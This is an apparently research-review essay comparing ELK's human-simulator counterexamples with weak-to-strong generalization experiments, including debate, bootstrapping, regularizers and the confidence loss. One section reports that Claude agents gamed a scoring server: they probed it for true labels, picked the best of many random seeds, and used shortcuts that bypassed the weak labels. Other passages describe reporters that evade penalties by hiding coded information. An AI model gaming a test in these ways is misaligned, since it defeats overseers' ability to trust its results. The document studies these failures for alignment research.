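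A side experiment without a competing goal is closer to ELK. Yang and colleagues compared students trained on weak labels with the same models trained on true labels, and looked at the questions that only the students got wrong. As the strong model improved, more of these were questions that it knew and its supervisor didn't. Yang and colleagues consider this ambiguous, since a stronger model knows more of the questions that the supervisor labels wrongly. The ambiguity hardly matters for ELK, because the student gives wrong answers where the strong model could have given right ones, whether or not it intends to deceive.

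Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a measure that needs true labels but no ceiling model. They calculate the share of the student's errors in which the student is "confidently wrong" (it gives the right answer a probability below 25%) while the weak model is "unsure" (it gives the right answer a probability between 25% and 75%). They trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates preferred replies, or by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards replies that a reward model scores highly.

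| Dataset | Weak model | Student | Variance of student's confidence | Blind-spot share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.016 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.088 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% |
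| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.050 | 7.3% |

The blind-spot share rises with the variance of the student's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.929 (0.893 without the extreme case of 45.7%). Osooli and colleagues propose the variance as an early warning sign, but describe the evidence as exploratory because it comes from only eight settings, all with Llama models and harmlessness data.

Part of the correlation is probably built into the definition, since a student can't be confidently wrong unless its confidence is far from 50%. If the average is near 50%, a probability below 25% is more than two standard deviations from the average when the variance is 0.014, but less than one when the variance is 0.088. Variance doesn't fully explain the blind-spot share, however. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance had less than half the blind-spot share of the student with the second highest.

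A student with a low blind-spot share could still be a human simulator. The measure deliberately excludes cases where both models confidently make the same mistake, and those are the errors a simulator would copy. Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes is a more direct test for copying. The blind-spot share is better at detecting a different problem, where the student becomes confident about something its supervisor never taught it.

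### Agents that searched for a higher PGR

Wen and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on raising PGR. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, using test questions that included two datasets the student hadn't trained on. But the agents received scores on these questions throughout their search, so the test set in effect became part of the development data.

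Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, gives results on tasks the agents hadn't optimized for. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging math answers and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's own judgements before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code.

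The announcement calls the method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective", but according to the technical post, that method had scored 0.78. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

For some of the agents' methods, PGR also measures something other than what Burns and colleagues intended. One method, which scored 0.93, first looks, without using any labels, for a direction in the strong model's activations that might track the right answer. It then uses the weak labels to help decide which end of the direction means "right" and which training examples to trust. Its high score isn't evidence that a student trained naively on weak labels would stop copying them, though the method may be a good way to elicit knowledge.

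The agents found several ways to cheat as well:

- On math, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and chose that answer without consulting the weak model.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of those groups contained more correct solutions.
- Agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
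- Agents extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one question and checking whether PGR went up.

In the last trick, changing a wrong answer to the right one raises PGR by 0.005 on a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. Someone who can see changes that small and submit without limit could recover the whole answer key in about a thousand attempts. The agents used the trick on the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this kind of behaviour only when the limit was very strict, around ten for the entire search.

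Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating. The shortcuts on math and code matter most for ELK, because they produced correct answers without using the weak labels or anything the strong model knew. A student trained on those answers could have a high PGR even though nobody had elicited any knowledge from it. Tests on harder questions didn't expose these shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked on those questions too. Anthropic recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the scores.

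## Do better or easier training labels favour the truthful reporter?

The human simulator passes ELK's baseline training because every training answer is one that a human observer would give. Christiano and colleagues try to fix this by changing the data in several ways. Each change rules out the previous bad reporter, but each time they can describe a better-informed one that still gets every training question right. Weak-to-strong researchers have tried similar changes, mostly because good labels are expensive.

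| Change to the training data | Bad reporter that still passes | Closest weak-to-strong method |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only what people can answer | Simulates an ordinary observer | Training on easy examples |
| Get labels from someone with inside knowledge | Reasons as well as possible with human concepts | Fewer but better labels |
| Give the labeller AI help | Reasons with the best concepts that the help can teach at an acceptable cost | Debate and critique |

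Testing any of these counterexamples requires questions on which the bad reporter and the truthful one would give different answers, and very few experiments include such questions.

### Training on easy questions

If people label only what they are sure about, the student has no errors to copy. In the Bayesian calculation for a supervisor with systematic errors, each label multiplied the odds of copying by about 1.38. When the true answer and the human's answer are always the same, the factor is exactly 1. Clean, easy labels therefore remove the pressure towards copying without adding any towards the truth. What the student does on harder questions depends on what it was already inclined to do.

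Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings are based on how well people do on them. They fine-tuned models on the true best moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Over the whole test set, the fine-tuned models did better than the original models, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On hard puzzles, defined as those rated above 2000, they did about as well as the original models or slightly worse.

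This is closer to ARC's counterexample than it looks. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or above, who didn't always play the best moves, so a model that continues a game predicts what a good human player would do. Training on easy puzzles didn't get the models beyond that level on hard positions. But the models may not have known the best moves in those positions, in which case there was no knowledge to elicit.

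For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently answer it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only true labels. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set, so training only on easy questions can reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. Large students still often did well when trained only on easy questions. Preliminary results also looked good when GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, though mistakes in the ranking could have put hard questions in the easy set.

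Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported stronger results. They mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They tested each model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

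If a model gets 60% of hard questions right with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, easy examples recover 0.8 of the gain from hard ones. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 0.7 and 1 on science, math and trivia questions. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's unsupervised accuracy as the baseline, so it excludes what the model can already do without supervision. They suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge from pretraining however hard the question, which is what ELK's builder would hope for.

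Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, think that such results are too optimistic. They took the recorded answers of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Accuracy improved mostly on neighbouring levels. When the levels were far apart, accuracy could be lower than without fine-tuning. Their difficulty scores correlated only weakly with most human measures, so they argue that earlier "hard" test sets contained many questions that are easy for models.

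That objection is weak for ELK, which is about questions that are hard for people but whose answers the model knows. Human difficulty is therefore the more relevant measure. Most models get Kordi and colleagues' hardest questions wrong, and a student that fails on those may not know the answers. The drops below the original accuracy are more worrying, because in those cases the model could do better before training. They could mean that the student learned to give simpler answers, or just that narrow fine-tuning damaged it.

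The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems helped with larger ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on easy problems didn't generalize to harder ones either. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy problems and then used it to supervise another model on hard ones. With human labels for only the three easiest of five difficulty levels, this did better than two standard methods that used labels from all five.

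Radhakrishnan and colleagues would rather avoid the jump in difficulty for now. They suggest that designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, but that people have worked on it for longer and can judge the results better. Developers could train a model on fields like cryptography and hope that the training carries over to safety research. This might make the model more useful, but ARC's human simulator would pass the training too, since people can check all the answers.

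Another approach is to train only on the examples the weak supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried this with the top 5% to 20% in each class. It helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* points to a possible reason: filtering out wrong labels can leave worse questions to train on, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones.

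Outside chess, these experiments provide little evidence about which of ARC's two reporters a student resembles, because people wrote the answers to the hard questions too. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) instead approaches the counterexample by building models that do well in training and then generalize badly. If a model behaves like a mixture of policies for different conditions, training may change which policy it expresses without changing the policies themselves. A model that can both tell the truth and say what people would say might be such a mixture. The constructions are artificial, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces it.

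### Labels from someone who knows more

ELK's next strategy uses a labeller with inside knowledge. A trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to tamper with it in ways that would fool other people, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets a training question wrong.

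Christiano and colleagues respond with a reporter that checks all 100. It reasons as well as it can using only concepts that people have. A human operator's tricks will fool it only if they also fool the predictor, and then the direct translator gets the question wrong too. The two reporters therefore do equally well in training. Their answers differ once the SmartVault finds an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands. The direct translator reports the attack, but the other reporter lacks the concepts to notice it.

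A true label is the closest thing to an operator's label in the weak-to-strong experiments, and in practice developers have to decide how many to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a true label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. The student, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on the weak labels first and then on the true ones.

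| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the labelling budget is small, it is better to buy weak labels, because a few true labels aren't enough to train on. With a large enough budget, it is best to buy only true labels. Larger students needed fewer true labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 true labels elicited most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mallen and Belrose think this kind of training elicits what a model already knows, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples can improve its answers to completely unrelated questions.

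This makes elicitation look cheap, but it doesn't affect ARC's counterexample. The true labels come from benchmarks that people wrote, and a reporter that reasons well with human concepts could match them all. Mallen and Belrose also couldn't compare methods that aim for more than 99% accuracy, because their benchmarks weren't reliable enough, and ELK would need far higher reliability than that.

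Another way to get better labels is to combine several weak supervisors. Sang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), using 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model, each trained on a different random sample of science questions. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.9%. The smallest student improved from 65.9% to 67.8% and the next smallest from 67.6% to 68.8%, while the largest stayed at 68.2%.

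Sang and colleagues suspect that the gap between the largest student and its supervisors was too wide. With about 2,000 test items, differences of a point or two could also be noise. If the pattern is real, this may be partly because combining supervisors cancels out their individual errors, which a large student may already avoid, but keeps the errors that all the supervisors share.

### AI help for the labeller

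If the problem is that human concepts are limited, AI assistants could help people learn new ones. Christiano and colleagues consider assistants trained through methods such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge. They assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. With their help, the operator could carry out and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

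The counterexample this time is that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than people can, even with excellent assistants. A future version of AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Because a solution to ELK must use few resources beyond those the system needs without it, the labeller is limited to the understanding those resources allow. A reporter that reasons well with that understanding passes training, but misses any attack that depends on knowledge people didn't have the resources to acquire.

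There are many ways to combine this kind of help with weak-to-strong training. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests collecting human judgements of debates and training the strongest available model to extend them to new debates. Leike is reluctant to rely on a "leap of faith on generalization" where nobody can check the answers, and also proposes using weak-to-strong training only to validate a model trained in another way. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest letting a rater ask the model to criticise both of its replies before choosing one. They also explain that researchers had usually studied the two approaches separately because a judge has to be fairly capable to follow an argument, while weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the student.

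Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, accepted a small gap in size between the supervisor, with seven billion parameters, and the student, with 14 billion. Two copies of the larger model debated each question for three turns. Four copies of the smaller model, each given transcripts of different debates, were trained on true labels to answer the questions, and their average prediction became the student's training label.

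| Task | Supervisor without debate | Ordinary student | Student with debate | Strong ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 76% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| Commonsense reading | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| Chat preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

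Debate raised accuracy by only about one point or less, despite the high PGRs. On chat preferences, even the ceiling is barely better than guessing, so the PGR of 70% there is almost meaningless. Most of the gain came from combining supervisors that had read different debates. With a single supervisor, the student gained at most 0.2 points over ordinary training. The PGR formula also uses the supervisor without debate as its baseline, so it counts better labels as recovered performance even if the student copies every remaining error.

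In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the labels themselves. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was right. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally by 7 to 16 points. Judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

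They also found that more rounds of argument after the first critique made no difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round during training helped, but only after weakening the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words.

Positive results like these can't resolve ARC's counterexample, because Christiano and colleagues already assume that assistance works and ask what happens to knowledge that it can't convey with reasonable resources. In Elasky and colleagues' programming task, a critic can point to an input on which the program fails, and the judge can check it. The transistor attack is a problem because there may be no explanation that people could check so easily.

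### Does bootstrapping correct errors or pass them on?

Developers could align a slightly superhuman model, use it to supervise a somewhat stronger one, and so on, instead of helping a person supervise a very strong model. ELK's list of data strategies has no exact equivalent, but this approach also relies on AI help to extend what people can label.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. Each model labelled 50,000 new chess puzzles for the next. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size at sizes where it had levelled off under ordinary training. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. They find this unsurprising, since chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between supervisor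 and student grew, and so the only one where small steps had a clear advantage.

Some of the chess gain may also come from avoiding the harm done by weak labels. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes played worse than the same models without any fine-tuning.

Rising accuracy shows that the chain corrects more errors than it adds, but not whether some errors survive every step. Suppose the first supervisor gets a share $E_0$ of all questions wrong. Some of its errors, on a share $c$ of all questions, are so easy to learn that every model in the chain copies them. Each student repeats a fraction $r$ of its supervisor's other errors. Ignoring new mistakes, the error after $n$ steps is

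$$E_n = c + (E_0 - c)\,r^n$$

With made-up values of $E_0 = 20\%$, $c = 10\%$ and $r = 0.5$, the error falls to 15%, 12.5% and then 11.25%. More steps bring it closer to 10% but never below. If the first student is a perfect human simulator, its labels for the next model contain the human's systematic errors, and that model could again learn either to report the truth or to imitate the human. Bootstrapping therefore can't solve the problem if the first student isn't truthful.

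Small steps also pair models that are likely to make similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gain less from supervisors like themselves. They also found that similarity depends mostly on the task, so this may matter less than it seems. Sang and colleagues propose a longer chain in which each newly aligned student becomes the next supervisor, but they tested only the earlier stage, where people still supervise.

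### Giving people the model's own concepts

ELK's most ambitious data strategy, imitative generalization, has no close weak-to-strong counterpart. It searches over possible changes to the human's Bayes net for the one that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. A person who adopted this new net would then operate the SmartVault and label what happens. The aim is to let people use any better concepts that gradient descent finds than human science does. Weak-to-strong methods can give the supervisor more information or add additional supervisors, but they don't search for new concepts in this way.

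The counterexample is a severe ontology mismatch. The net that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and someone thinking only in its terms could predict the footage but not say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the source code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might eventually work out which parts of the code correspond to ordinary objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they saw it, but they would still need a way to find it. Searching for a reporter that fits labelled examples could produce a human simulator again. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough, and turn to penalties that could make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

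## Do regularizers and consistency losses favour the truthful reporter?

In ELK, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer to every training question, so training needs some other reason to prefer one of them. Christiano and colleagues look for that reason inside the reporter. They add a regularizer to the training loss, which is a penalty on some property of the reporter:

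$$\text{total loss} = \text{question-answering loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters have the same question-answering loss, even a small λ can determine which one training favours. In weak-to-strong experiments, the losses are rarely equal. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in ways the student can predict, and each mismatch with a label counts as a loss of 1. A student that copies the labels then has an average loss 0.2 lower per question than a truthful one, so training favours the truthful student only if λ times the difference in penalties exceeds 0.2.

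### Penalties on the human simulator

The simplest regularizer penalizes the reporter's complexity. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how every concept relates to the others, while the direct translator only has to encode how each concept appears in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where diamonds are, so that the translator needs only a few concepts.

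As in the Game of Life, the counterexample is a predictor so detailed that the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator. This can happen even for a single question. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may first have to identify atoms, molecules and solid objects. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic, though they think translation could already be complex for existing networks.

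A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favouring the translator, because the simulator has to redo the human's inference for each question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, looking something up may mean reading a great many of them, and the time needed to simulate a person stays the same. The penalty then works only if the training questions require inference that is very slow for the simulator but easy for the translator. Questions about an encrypted message would not help, because the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than their earlier ones and leave open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage.

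The next penalty, from Christiano and colleagues, counts the reporter's own computation and all the computation behind whatever it reads. The translator needs the predictor's computation only up to the point where it has worked out what happened to the diamond, while the simulator needs the footage, which the predictor works out last. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator's answer also depends on whether the rip will show on camera.

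This fails if the thief is more careful. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes sooner than the honest reporter, but its answer is wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

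Christiano and colleagues also try penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would give nonsense on a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator reads only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The counterexample is a simulator that avoids the penalty by first checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor and answering nonsense if not. It has to store a description of that predictor, but the description can be short even if the predictor is large, just as a few physical laws can govern an enormous number of atoms.

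The last penalty is for answers that look suspicious when compared across many inputs. Suppose the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief from taking the diamond. The chance of camera tampering is usually 1% too, but action sequences that repeatedly access one location in memory raise it to 49%. The predictor has learned this. The human notices the memory access but doesn't know that it matters.

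For these sequences, the footage shows a diamond about half the time. The human sees two equally likely explanations for that, so the simulator splits the 50% between them:

| Reporter | Tampering | Theft stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% |

The translator's answers treat the two events as independent, since it reports both about 0.5% of the time, which is roughly 49% of 1%. If the simulator's answers were also independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. It almost never does, because either event is enough to explain the footage. This negative correlation suggests that the answers were inferred from the footage, and training could penalize it.

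The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and then adjusts them until the odd correlations disappear. Choosing the right adjustments requires finding where the human is wrong, which seems to require running the full predictor. But a model only twice as large as the human's might find the same mistakes, and running it many times would still take far less compute than running the predictor if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight".

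*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that, if we had to deal with a powerful AI immediately, we could train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that disagrees with what people would say is probably worth listening to, unless training has rewarded it for being alarming or merely different.

### Proposals from the ELK prize

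The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and many of them were new penalties. *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexample that defeats them.

One group starts from two situations with identical footage, but the diamond is safe in only one of them. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters for varied answers. A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a human would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then differ between the two situations for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

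Other entrants asked for answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers might not help with that, but answers containing coded information would. The reporter could hide this information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In his example, a thief commits ten robberies and puts up a fake screen faster each time, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth robbery and the tenth, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty therefore favours the translator if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences,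 inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly while reversing the meaning, so the translator's answers would also change suddenly.

Another proposal, similar to bootstrapping, is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalize each predictor's reporter for differing from the previous one. The first predictor might be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and small updates might then keep later reporters honest. But a predictor can start using a second, very different way of predicting, at first with very little weight. The direct translator then has to learn to translate all of the new part at once, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will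 stay honest.

### Regularizing a strong student

The weak-to-strong experiments test something like two of ELK's five penalties.

| ELK penalty | Closest weak-to-strong method | Result in Burns and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Early stopping on weak labels | Avoids about a third of the PGR lost to overtraining on language tasks |
| Complexity | Weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates | No significant improvement |
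| Computation time | None | |
| Reading late-computed variables | None | |
| Working with many predictors | None | |
| Inconsistency across inputs | Consistency across paraphrases | No improvement on a few language datasets |

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and low-rank updates restrict how fine-tuning can change each layer. Burns and colleagues hoped that these would stop the student from fitting its supervisor's errors. They also tried averaging the student's weights over training and using a loss designed for noisy labels, but neither helped. Stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaks does help, but it isn't a valid method because finding the peak requires the correct answers.

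These were preliminary tests without much tuning. Burns and colleagues also point out that their students were already bad at copying the weak labels, so regularization could matter more for a student that copies easily, as one with human supervisors might. Such a student could also defeat this kind of penalty more easily than ELK's simulator does, because a network that already predicts people well would need only a small change to start answering as they would. Keeping the student close to its pretrained state would then do little to prevent imitation.

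For the consistency test, the student rephrased each question, and an extra loss term penalized it for answering the two versions differently. This is much weaker than ELK's check, which compares answers about different situations. Someone who is fooled by the footage will be fooled however the question is worded, so a human simulator can pass the paraphrase test unchanged.

Theorists have given regularization a larger role than these experiments do. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that existing theories mostly attribute the student's gains to some advantage over its teacher, such as greater capacity, heavier regularization or early stopping, and asks whether any such advantage is necessary. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and finds that a student can filter out the random variation in its teacher's labels.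 But if the teacher can't represent part of the truth, this limits the student too, because matching the teacher keeps it from learning things it otherwise could. In ELK's terms, the student would avoid the human's careless mistakes but still share the human's blind spots.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, brief training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer as the data grows. The original model and the weak labels are both biased, and in general no mixture of the two removes the bias.

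### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had much more success with a loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_{\text{weak}}$ the supervisor's. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}(f, f_{\text{weak}}) + \alpha \cdot \text{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. For a target $y$, it equals $-y \ln f - (1-y)\ln(1-f)$. The term $\hat f_t$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

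Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the loss is the same as training on a single mixed label, $(1-\alpha) f_{\text{weak}} + \alpha \hat f_t$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The mixed label is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

Ordinary training would pull the student's prediction down from 0.8 towards 0.3. The confidence loss instead raises it slightly, to 0.825, so the student still disagrees with its supervisor.

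How much disagreement the loss permits depends on α. On a single question, a student that answers "yes" can hold its position only if the mixed label stays above 0.5, which requires

$$f_{\text{weak}} > \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0.75 this is always true, so the student can overrule even a completely certain supervisor. At α = 0.2, it can overrule only a supervisor that assigns "yes" a probability of at least 0.375. The slow increase in α therefore matters, since the student must first learn the task from the weak labels.

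The choice of threshold also assumes balanced classes. Burns and colleagues adjust $t$ so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", because half of the answers in their datasets are "yes". Suppose this puts the threshold at 0.85 in one batch. The student's 0.8 now rounds down to 0, the mixed label becomes 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the loss pushes the student firmly towards "no". The adjustment made little difference for most datasets but helped a lot in a few. Burns and colleagues got poor results from confidence losses when the classes were very unbalanced.

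*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests estimating the proportion of each label from the supervisor's predictions when the labels aren't evenly split. That would be risky for ELK, where a supervisor who can't detect tampering will also underestimate how common it is. The adjustment is also impractical when there are many possible answers, as with open-ended questions.

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse. It also reduced the harm from training too long. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones added about 5 points of PGR with the confidence loss, compared with about 15 under ordinary training.

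### What if human opinion is more salient than the truth?

The confidence loss strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards, whether or not it is true, so it helps only if the student leans more towards the truth than towards the answer its supervisor would give. Burns and colleagues expect the student to lean towards the truth because a pretrained model should already have a salient representation of the task, meaning one that training can easily find and use.

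In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris (2023) object that "what humans think" could be more salient to a model than "what is true". They consider this very likely for models pretrained on human text. Neither confidence nor consistency would then be enough to favour the truthful reporter. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for the truth inside a model without labels, depends on a similar assumption about salience.

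In the example with the 0.8 student, suppose instead that the right answer is "no", the supervisor has checked carefully and gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3, and the student's 0.8 comes from a popular misconception. The calculation is the same, but the loss now helps preserve the misconception against a correct label. A confidence loss would also barely penalize ELK's human simulator, which is already 99.99% sure in the faked footage example that the diamond is in the room.

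The evidence mostly supports the objection. Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answer as salient as possible by putting it in the prompt, and the confidence loss barely helped, though this is an extreme case. Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris take Burns and colleagues' failure to find a method that works on every task as some evidence that no fully general method exists. They would rather work on special cases with more structure to exploit.

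### Making the right answer easier to find

If salience matters, developers could try to increase it before using any weak labels. Burns and colleagues do this with generative fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict text related to the task. The idea comes from earlier work in which a network trained to predict online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment. Burns and colleagues improved their reward models by using this method with chat text, and adding early stopping on true labels brought the reward models' PGR to 30–40%.

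Some of the replies in that data came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about what a good reply looks like. It is also unclear which concept became more salient, because predicting chat text could just as easily teach a model to recognise replies that people like as replies that are actually good. Human preference data can't distinguish the two.

The linear-probe results measure salience more directly. A linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible, so using one amounts to a very strict complexity penalty. Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the accuracy of probes trained on true labels from 72% to 78%, which is 60% of the way to the 82% reached by full fine-tuning on true labels. The 78% probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers.

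The student's network therefore contained better answers than the student gave. Burns and colleagues suggest a two-step method: training on weak labels makes the concept more linear, and a simple probe then reads it. This is encouraging for ELK, but the 78% probe needed true labels to find the right direction. With human labels, the probe might instead find the direction for "a person would say yes". Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about interpretability research: a neuron that seems to represent the diamond might actually represent people's beliefs about it.

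### Tests on open models

EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with eight billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 on two standard tests. Coin flips would produce 16 or more wins out of 21 only 1.3% of the time. But the two tests also account for the size of each difference, so the margins were probably larger where the confidence loss did worse than where it did better.

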